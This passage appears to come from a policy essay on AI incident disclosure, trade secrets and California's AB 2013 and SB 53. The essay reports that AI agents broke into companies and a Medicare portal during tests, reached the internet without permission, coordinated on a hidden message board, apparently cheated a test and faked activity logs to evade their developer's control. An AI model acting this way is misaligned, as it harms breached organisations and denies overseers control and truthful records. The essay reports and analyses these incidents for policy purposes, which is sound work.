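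However, Google did tell the three companies and the federal authorities, though not the public. Irregular also says it notified every relevant developer in late July, according to Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*. Other developers therefore had the chance to fix the same fault in their tests. Google's silence mostly hurt its customers, outside researchers and legislators, who were debating new rules that summer with an incomplete list of incidents.

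Philadelphia's police criticised Anthropic for taking about two months to detect and report the police tip. Anthropic said it had not noticed the tip earlier. Under a law that counted days from discovery, the company would probably have been considered fairly prompt.

### An email to a public inbox

OpenAI notified the Australian government by emailing an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, receives security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, and staff found it nearly 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident's impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September. The institute had opened early that year and might have seemed the obvious place to send such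 a report, but nobody told it until after a minister's representative asked whether anyone had.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) presents the choice of inbox as part of OpenAI's poor handling of the breach. The criticism is fair, but OpenAI had some reason for the choice. Security researchers use such addresses to report flaws, and OpenAI's email described a flaw, offered supporting evidence and proposed a briefing. Australia had no dedicated address for a developer to report that its own agent had exploited a flaw. It also had no settled list of who in government should be told next, and the news passed from a security team to the prime minister through a series of ad hoc calls and briefings.

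A better channel would have fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI had staff in Australia, and the country's signals intelligence agency contacted them the day after it learned of the incident. Someone at OpenAI could have phoned the government as well as emailing. Even if every office had heard on 10 September, the government would have gained nine days, far fewer than the 83 that had already passed.

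The government also contributed to the delay in telling the public. On 18 September the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to make anything about the break-in public without both sides' consent. Ministerial staff worried that the company would announce the break-in first. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it at a press conference in New York, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long".

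### What US law required

No US federal law required AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, according to a Reuters explainer that CNA published on 16 September. Companies had to look to laws written for other purposes, and those laws did not cover most of the break-ins.

The Securities and Exchange Commission requires a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material to investors. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed at the time. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was, but three intrusions that caused no damage would hardly affect its share price.

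All fifty states require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal information leak. Fischer and Presta point out that most of the reported break-ins exposed no such information. For example, OpenAI's agent took aggregate health statistics and file names from Medicare, and the company found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. These laws also place the duty to notify mainly on the organisation that was breached, which may not know about the breach even though the developer does.

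The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include a developer advertising its models as safe while hiding known weaknesses. But this is a power to punish misleading conduct after the fact, and it sets no deadline, form or address for reporting an incident.

Criminal law is also hard to apply. Under the main federal hacking statute, prosecutors must show that someone intentionally entered a computer without authorisation, and when an agent acted on its own, it is hard to say who had that intent. The Justice Department could try to argue that a developer knowingly or recklessly allowed the misconduct, which gives developers a reason to be careful about what they write down.

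California had a reporting law for frontier developers, but none of the break-ins clearly met its threshold. Until October, the White House had not told developers to disclose such incidents immediately. So when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were deciding over the summer what to reveal, they could mostly stay silent in the United States without breaking a reporting rule. Cruise, by contrast, left a fact out of a report it had to file.

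### What followed disclosure

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The inquiry began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks after the confirmation, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. The demands cover subjects including safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

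Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the FTC's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If so, the disclosure did not cause the inquiry, although it probably made it more focused. Investigators can learn from OpenAI's technical report that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that staff let the test continue, and they can now ask for every message about that decision.

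In September, Senator Josh Hawley also opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attack itself did more to prompt this inquiry than OpenAI's disclosure did. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI announced its role, and a large attack on a well-known company was always likely to interest politicians once someone traced it. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in October, the day before the FTC sent its demands, though that suit may have little to do with the break-ins.

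Almost everything that followed the Medicare break-in resulted from OpenAI's email. If nobody would have discovered the break-in otherwise, OpenAI could have stayed silent and avoided the hearing, the apologies, a government task force and a review of whether it had broken Australian law. The government also gained another argument for the AI safety legislation it plans for 2027. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of the break-in "relatively minor". The reaction would surely have been milder if the email had arrived in August, so some of what OpenAI suffered was due to the delay. But even a prompt email would have left the company worse off than no email, as long as nobody else found out, and a voluntary system has to overcome that incentive.

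Both Google's silence and OpenAI's openness drew critical coverage. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) complained that Google had kept quiet for months. OpenAI published 37 pages about the Hugging Face attack, and on the same day Axios used that account for *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Without those pages, reporters would have had much less to write about the warnings. They would have written about what OpenAI was refusing to explain instead, but a company lawyer could reasonably point out that the most damaging details came from OpenAI itself.

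Hoefer describes the same problem for courts. A candid report may show what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Those details help prevent the next incident, but they also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The problem became more pressing for Anthropic when it filed papers for a stock-market listing in late October. Investors can compare the risks described in those papers with Anthropic's earlier incident reports, and may sue if the papers omit something important. After a listing, the four-day rule for material cybersecurity incidents would also apply to Anthropic.

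### The outside investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI also invited two outside organisations to examine the Hugging Face attack, although no US law required it to. They were METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and the terms of their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment.

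They had substantial access. They read or analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' step-by-step reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up without permission. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI let them use one of its models for free to process the material, and they estimate this use was worth about $400,000. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, all meant to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

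The original plan was for Wijk and colleagues to spend two days on site. For their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. That sample was useful for studying how the intruders behaved, but a poor basis for estimating how many agents joined them. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The researchers substantially revised their report after each return visit. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have published a much less reliable report, and readers might not have known that it was.

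The agreement limited the researchers to seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. It also set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) drew attention to this narrow window. The researchers could not investigate the agents' similar behaviour in May, how training had produced it, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how good the company's response and planned repairs were.

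OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except the general terms of the arrangement. One passage it cut concerned how it had trained and used the main model. In return, the researchers could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without agreeing with them on how to describe the gap. They reported no such removals. This is a sensible compromise between trade secrecy and openness, since readers learn that something is missing without being told what it is.

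The researchers could not run that model. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated the model and restricted access to it after the attack. This was good security, but it makes the behaviour harder to reproduce. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of their analysis. It was the other model involved in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. They found errors in its work, worried that it was too charitable to the agents, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

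The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already said a thorough investigation would need to include running all the models involved, tracing the behaviour back to the training that caused it, and checking whether the planned remedies would work. METR thought this could take weeks or months. It received good records and help from staff, but not access to the main model or the freedom to look for root causes.

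Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent. Their praise deserves a little scepticism because METR will need developers' cooperation again, but they are probably right that early access for outsiders is valuable. The exercise's main weakness as a model for regulators is that OpenAI could decide whether it happened and what it covered. METR and Redwood studied the agents, and their agreement left out OpenAI's handling of the incident, so their report cannot show whether anyone at the company kept quiet about something they understood. Quinn Emanuel, by contrast, read Cruise's internal messages to establish what employees knew and whom they told.

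### Did the companies hide the break-ins or miss them?

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. This is the best evidence that OpenAI had missed the attack rather than concealed it, because a company trying to hide an attack would not usually contact the victim for help with credentials.

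Yet people at OpenAI had seen signs of the problem for weeks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. After the alert on 27 June, responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Another alert on 5 July led responders to evidence that an internal service had been taken over. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

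OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time. It admits that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Something similar happened at Cruise, where the paralegal writing the crash report did not know what dozens of colleagues knew. OpenAI's explanation is believable, though the company has the most to gain from it.

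The evidence that the companies concealed incidents is stronger for the period after they understood what had happened. OpenAI had logged the Medicare break-in at least 29 days before it told Australia. In another case, its agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* repeats a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI replied that it had treated the posts as misalignment similar to cases it had already shared, and that its lawyers had not discouraged an investigation.

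OpenAI's reason for not publicising the wiki episode was that it was misalignment of a kind people already knew about, while one of Google's reasons for not publicising the Gemini break-ins was that it thought they were not misalignment. When companies decide for themselves how to classify incidents, either classification can lead them not to disclose.

Most of the delay before anyone affected heard seems to have come from poor detection. Developers then waited deliberately, though some of that waiting is better described as slowness than as concealment. Google made the clearest decision to say nothing publicly, but it told the affected companies and the authorities, so "hid" is too strong without "from the public". The reported silence about the wiki looks worse, but the evidence for it is weaker.

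Protecting candid reports would do little to fix poor detection. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because it reviewed billions of past test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. In late July it described only a small number of other cases. By October it had notified over 100 organisations and was spending more than $500,000 a day on such reviews. A company that searched less would have found fewer break-ins to report.

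Anthropic told the same inquiry that it was not aware of any incidents involving Australian government websites. The committee could not tell from this answer alone whether Anthropic's agents had behaved better there or the company had searched less thoroughly.

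## xAI's lawsuit and the protection of trade secrets

Developers mostly chose what to reveal about the break-ins of 2026, but they had less choice about training data. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data used to train their models. Three days before the law took effect, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued the state's attorney general to block it. In its complaint, xAI calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

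Training data has some bearing on safety. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, notes that a model may score well on a test only because the questions were in its training data. Knowing the sources also helps outsiders judge the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material online to make future models misbehave. But the case matters here mainly because a developer could use xAI's arguments to challenge a law requiring it to publish safety tests.

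### What AB 2013 requires

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) sets out the 12 topics listed in the statute. A developer must name the sources or owners of its datasets, describe the kinds of data and roughly how much it used, and give the dates of collection. It must also state whether it bought or licensed the data, whether the data include personal information or copyrighted work, how it cleaned the data, and whether it used synthetic data. The duty covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and small companies are not exempt.

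The summary only has to be "high-level". Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that developers can withhold the full datasets, the model's architecture and its weights, which are the numbers set by training. However, the law has no exception for trade secrets. It also specifies no penalty, so to enforce it the attorney general would probably have to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law.

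OpenAI and Anthropic had both published summaries by the time Hattingh wrote in January. OpenAI's summary lists broad categories of data, such as public material, data from partners, and information from users and human trainers, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection. xAI has posted a similarly broad summary. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), which supports the law in court, argues that xAI complied without apparent harm to its business.

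Two competitors with plenty of secrets of their own have complied, so compliance probably doesn't have to reveal anything valuable. This is decent evidence against xAI's case, but the companies chose their own level of detail, and California could still decide that they should have given more. The summaries may also reveal no secrets because they contain so little. A researcher could not learn from OpenAI's broad categories whether a particular safety test had ended up in the training data.

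### The rulings so far

xAI made three constitutional claims. It argued that California was taking its property without paying, forcing it to speak, and enforcing a law too vague to follow. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against xAI while the case went on.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the California law. He accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown how its own differed from its competitors'. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticising the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". He did see a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but xAI needed to show that it was likely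 to succeed.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and several other western states, and three judges heard the case on 18 November. They appeared sceptical of xAI, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, and cited the court's earlier decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judge Danielle Forrest also pressed California's lawyer on where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused his own case in the meantime, and developers still have to publish. No court has yet given a final answer on whether the law is constitutional.

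The speech claim could matter more than the property claim because it doesn't depend on having a trade secret. US courts usually apply their strictest test to laws that compel speech, and an easier one to laws about commercial speech, such as advertising. Bernal applied an intermediate test. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a separate case about drug prices, lists things that consumers might like to know but businesses may prefer not to discuss. One is "what internal analysis shows about a product's efficacy and its flaws", which would cover safety information. LawAI, a research institute, warns that xAI's arguments would also call into question the frontier AI laws of California and New York. xAI concedes in a footnote that courts may be more lenient about health and safety warnings, so a warning label requirement would probably survive,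 but a duty to publish test reports is less certain to.

### The property argument

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. xAI's argument needs three premises:

1. A trade secret is property.
2. Forced publication destroys it.
3. A state that destroys property must pay for it or stop.

The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property protected by the Takings Clause. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains why this matters so much to AI companies. Copyright requires a human author, so it may not cover weights produced by automatic training, and patents don't cover abstract ideas, which often leaves trade secrecy as the only protection.

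But a company also has to show that the information it must publish is a trade secret, and xAI has struggled to do this. Hattingh imagines that xAI has invented an unusually good rule for filtering data. xAI could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule. xAI replies that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources. That could be true of a particular source. If xAI had quietly licensed a large machinery company's repair manuals, for example, naming the company would let competitors seek the same license. To win, xAI would need evidence of something like this, but so far it has argued mostly in general terms.

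The second premise is nearly true by definition when the whole secret is disclosed, because information that everyone knows isn't secret. Partial disclosure is harder to classify. xAI's boldest claim is that AB 2013 is a "per se" taking, like a government seizing a field to build a road. Courts don't weigh the public benefit in such cases. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won with this theory over a trade secret. The closest case was *Philip Morris v. Reilly* in 2002, when a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients. One of the two judges in the majority thought that disclosure destroyed the property entirely, but the other relied on the ordinary balancing test.

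The Ninth Circuit has since rejected the per se theory in a dispute over an Oregon law on drug prices. Koh (2025) wrote for the court in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* that judges should apply the balancing test to such claims. The drug industry has asked the Supreme Court to review that decision, and xAI filed its brief in support. Unless the Supreme Court intervenes, the per se claim looks nearly hopeless in California.

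The third premise concerns the remaining test, the balancing test. Courts consider how much the owner loses, what kind of action the government took and why, and whether the owner had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the government would leave the property alone. For trade secrets, this expectation has mattered most.

In *Monsanto*, the protection of a company's data depended on what the government had promised when it received them. Companies that wanted to sell a pesticide had to send research data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For some years, the government promised by statute to keep the data secret. Congress then changed the statute so that the agency could disclose some of the data and use them when approving competitors' products. Monsanto sued, and the Supreme Court held that applying the new rules to data submitted under the promise could be a taking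 of the company's property. For data submitted after the change, there was no taking, because Monsanto knew the terms and applied anyway.

California never promised AI developers secrecy. xAI argues that this shouldn't matter, since the Court protected pesticide makers' expectations even though their industry had been heavily regulated for decades. xAI is right that heavy regulation did not defeat Monsanto's claim, but Monsanto had an explicit promise. *Philip Morris* helps xAI more, because the tobacco companies won without a promise, based on a long tradition of letting them keep ingredients secret. Hattingh doubts that any such tradition exists for summaries of AI training data, which are a new kind of information in a young industry.

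xAI's best point is about timing. California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024 but applied it to models released as far back as 2022. A developer could leave the California market to avoid the duty for future models, but it cannot go back and decide not to have released an old one.

A successful claim does not necessarily block a disclosure law. In *Monsanto*, the statute provided for arbitration to value companies' data, and the Court approved that arrangement. The Massachusetts tobacco law offered no route to compensation, and the court struck down the whole statute. A legislature can therefore keep its disclosure rule by providing a way for companies to claim compensation. For a summary as general as OpenAI's, the amount owed would probably be small.

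Under current law, xAI will probably lose its property claim, mainly because AB 2013 requires so little detail. A law that forced developers to publish the design of their safeguards would be much easier to challenge in court.

### Telling the regulator alone

All of this applies less strongly when a firm tells only a regulator. The second premise fails, because the information stays secret as long as the regulator keeps it confidential. The firm then has to consider how reliably the regulator will do that.

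The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets or other confidential business information, but only where the disclosure is "not authorized by law". The law firm Baker Botts, in *When Algorithms Meet Regulators*, warns AI companies that this exception is wide, because other statutes can authorize disclosure. For instance, the EPA may reveal pesticide formulas, and the National Transportation Safety Board may publish accident data that contain trade secrets. By contrast, Congress has restricted the disclosure of trade secrets by the Federal Trade Commission, which demanded safety records from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. A firm's protection therefore depends on which agency holds its report. The Act covers only federal staff, so state law needs to protect the confidential incident and risk reports filed with California.

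Members of the public can also request the report under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives them a right to federal records but exempts confidential commercial information. Companies once had to show that release would cause them substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Information now counts as confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. In 2023, a federal appeals court ruled in a case against the Federal Aviation Administration that broad promises of "transparency" do not cancel a company's expectation of confidentiality.

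An agency can therefore easily reassure a nervous firm by promising confidentiality in writing before the report arrives. The promise helps protect the firm against a records request and, under *Monsanto*, against a later decision to publish. But because nobody has to show competitive harm any more, the exemption can also keep merely embarrassing results from the public.

Some risk remains. Hackers can breach an agency, or an official can send a file to the wrong person, and prosecuting the official won't make the information secret again. Congress can pass a statute that authorises disclosure. An official who has read about a developer's methods can also take a job with a competitor.

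xAI has found out how little the courts may do about that last risk. It sued OpenAI for allegedly poaching employees and encouraging them to steal secrets, including source code. In June 2026 a judge dismissed the suit for the second time, finding that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI has appealed. Still, that dispute was about a developer's own staff, who know far more than a regulator is ever likely to. Reporting to an agency adds a fairly small risk to one that the company already runs whenever an engineer resigns.

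Oregon's experience with drug prices is also mildly reassuring. Drug companies must send the state their costs, profits and reasons for raising prices, and can mark entries as trade secrets. The state may publish those entries anyway if the public interest requires it. According to the industry, companies had marked more than 10,500 items by the end of 2023, and the state had not disclosed any of them.

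### Which parts of a safety test are trade secrets?

Suppose a developer gives its model 200 tasks to test whether it can break into company networks. (All figures here are invented.) The model completes 31% of the tasks with ordinary instructions and 58% with a prompting method staff developed over several months. The developer then adds a safeguard, a second model that screens requests. It blocks 95% of harmful requests, but only 60% when the attacker splits the request into innocent-looking pieces.

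A useful test, from the definition in Oregon's law, is whether the information gives its user an advantage over competitors who do not know or use it.

| Part of the evaluation | Plausible trade secret? | Other effects of publication |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 tasks | Yes, if they were costly to write and a rival could reuse them | Later models may train on them, which would spoil the test |
| The scores, 31% and 58% | Usually not, once the model is on sale | Embarrassment, and perhaps lost customers |
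| The prompting method | Yes, the strongest claim of all | Attackers could get more out of the model |
| The safeguard's design | Yes | Attackers could look for ways round it |
| The safeguard's block rates, 95% and 60% | Usually not | Embarrassment, and a hint to attackers if the weakness is described |

A competitor that learned the prompting method could use it immediately, perhaps to improve its own product, but it could do little with the 58% score except mention it to customers. Losing customers because they learned something true about the model would hurt the developer, but trade secret law doesn't exist to prevent that kind of loss.

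The distinction is not always this clear. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, notes that the fact that a developer has achieved some capability can itself be a trade secret, so an unreleased model's scores have a stronger claim to protection. Knowledge of what does not work can also qualify, so the developer's lawyers could argue that the 60% figure would save a rival from building the same poor safeguard. That argument seems weak, though not absurd, if the figure is shared without the safeguard's design.

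A regulator checking the test would need everything in the table. The public would need only both scores, both block rates and a general account of the method. Both scores are necessary because publishing only the 31% score would make the model look about half as capable as it is.

### Too much black ink or too little on paper

Most frontier developers publish a safety plan that describes how they test for catastrophic risks and how they will respond to them. State bills to make these plans compulsory let developers redact trade secrets. In a September 2025 article on bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois, Hattingh found that none had a proper process for checking or contesting the redactions. The laws that California and New York later passed also exempt trade secrets.

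A developer might promise in its plan to delay any model that completes more than 50% of the hacking tasks under the strongest known prompting method. Readers can still hold the developer to the 50% threshold if it blacks out the prompting method, but if it also blacks out the number, nobody outside the company can tell whether it has kept the promise.

Some redactions like this would be honest. Hattingh gives the example of an efficient new testing procedure that a competitor could copy from a one-line description of its basic premise. Other redactions would be opportunistic, because the definition of a trade secret is broad and often nobody tests a claim until it reaches court. In Oregon, companies made 4,865 trade secret claims in their first 1,112 reports, or more than four per report. This doesn't prove that they overclaimed, since production costs can be real secrets, but it suggests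 that companies will claim trade secrets if the reporting form lets them.

Banning redaction creates the opposite problem, because the developer writes the plan and can keep a method secret by not describing it. The plan might say only "We test thoroughly for cyber risks." A careful company might publish a vague plan like this and keep a detailed one for its staff, which does no harm internally but leaves the public uninformed. A less careful company might write only the vague plan, so its staff would have no detailed one either. Redaction at least shows that something is missing, so people can ask about it. OpenAI, for example, let the METR and Redwood investigators tell readers if it had removed anything important.

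Hattingh proposes two changes. The first would limit the exemption so that a developer could not use trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk or the plan for managing it. The developer could still withhold that information on security grounds. The second would require the developer to send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge them. If challenged, the developer would get a hearing and could suggest another way to convey the same information before publishing a revised plan. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already make companies justify their secrecy claims and let members of the public ask for a challenge.

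In the example above, the attorney general would probably let the developer black out the prompting method but make it restore the 50% figure. The attorney general's office would need staff who can tell the difference, or the review would become a formality.

Musser, also writing in Lawfare, is more concerned with helping disclosure laws survive court challenges. He advises lawmakers to stop treating transparency as the answer to every AI problem, since a numerical safety standard can work without public disclosure. If they make disclosure a condition of a benefit such as a licence, they should avoid promising to keep the information secret. They should also give companies a way to claim compensation, such as arbitration, so that a court has less reason to strike down the whole law. Finally, they should be ready to litigate, because courts have traditionally given governments more leeway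 in emergencies and public health matters.

The advice not to promise secrecy is sound for a law about publication, but it creates a problem for a safe channel. Firms have good reason to send as little as possible to a regulator that reserves the right to publish everything. A regulator that promises complete secrecy may receive more information, but under *Monsanto* it may have to compensate firms if it later discloses that information to warn the public.

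A narrower promise of secrecy would avoid most of this conflict. The regulator could guarantee secrecy for test tasks, prompting methods and safeguard designs, but tell firms before they report that it may publish scores and failure rates. If these terms worked badly, the legislature could change them for future reports, as Congress did with pesticides. Firms would still have a reason to hide bad scores, because publication would embarrass them.

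## Confidential filings under California's frontier AI law

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) keeps all of developers' incident reports from the public. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers send their reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. SB 53 protects the secrecy of those reports fairly well, but it doesn't stop anyone who obtains a report from using it against the company. It also defines a reportable incident so narrowly that state officials think the attack on Hugging Face didn't count.

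### What developers must file

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. Those whose revenue, counting affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year are large frontier developers, and must also send regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

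A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal for these reports, which members of the public can also use. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer that learns more later may amend its report, whereas the federal order that covered Cruise required updates.

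The internal-use summaries cover models that a company's own staff use, often before anyone outside can. A large developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from this use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company has a reason to make fewer or worse assessments if it has to report only those it makes and no law sets a minimum standard for them. SB 53 partly deals with this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety plan that covers internal use, although they write the plan themselves.

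If a large developer fails to report, the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the act sets no fine for those that fail to do so.

A fine of this size barely changes the earlier calculation. Adding it to the $100 million cost of exposure means that reporting costs the company less once the chance of exposure is above 19.8%, rather than 20%. Breaking the law might hurt a company in other ways. Cruise, for example, lost its permits, but SB 53 doesn't create a permit that California could suspend.

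### Who can read a report and what they can do with it

SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests, so competitors and journalists can't get them that way. Cal OES must also restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to see them.

Cal OES or the attorney general can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The clause allowing this does not mention internal-use summaries, so they probably cannot be shared this way. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because information about unreleased models is perhaps the most likely to matter for national security, and the federal government is usually better placed than a state to act on it.

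Starting in 2027, Cal OES will publish an annual report with anonymized and combined information about incidents. As Johnson (2025) noted in CalMatters, the report won't identify which models were dangerous. There are so few frontier developers that Cal OES may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep readers from guessing which ones were involved.

SB 53 does not bar anyone from using a report in enforcement or in a lawsuit, and it expressly preserves existing rights and remedies. The attorney general can therefore read a developer's report and sue over what it describes. An injured person could probably ask a court to make the developer hand over its copy, since the act exempts reports only from requests for government records. Cal OES is a little like an independent receiver because it cannot impose fines under the act, but this gives developers little protection if the attorney general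 can read the same report.

SB 53 therefore offers only confidentiality, which was not enough to make the company report in the earlier example of the deleted customer records. Confidentiality helps a company that is worried about its trade secrets or reputation, but it does little for one that fears being sued. A cautious lawyer would advise a company worried about lawsuits to file an accurate but very short report, which the form allows.

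### Did the Hugging Face attack qualify?

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face plainly fell outside three of them.

| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or removing them, that results in death or bodily injury | No known death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Damage far below the catastrophic level |
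| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no known death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

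The deception clause is the only one of the four clauses that requires no actual harm, so the dispute is over whether the attack met all of its conditions. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that it was far from clear whether it had.

They accepted that the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since the agents had got around its restrictions and seemed to be trying to pass a test with stolen answers. But the agents might also have been using every means available to complete their task, and outsiders did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The case for deception is stronger now because the independent investigation published in late August found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local.

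The exception for tests designed to elicit deception probably doesn't apply to this attack. The attack happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking skill on a set task in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company. If the exception covered everything a model does during any test, developers would have to report very little of what goes wrong before release.

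The last condition, a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena thought that an attack with no injuries and limited financial damage fell far short of the mass harm the law describes. A lawyer could answer that the agents had carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, two of the three routes to catastrophe in the law's definition. SB 53 doesn't specify a baseline for the increase or a way to measure the risk, so both readings are defensible.

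Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This is true, but it doesn't identify which condition the attack didn't meet. Legislators may not have noticed any question about whether the attack was reportable. Their background paper for the hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and omits the deception clause.

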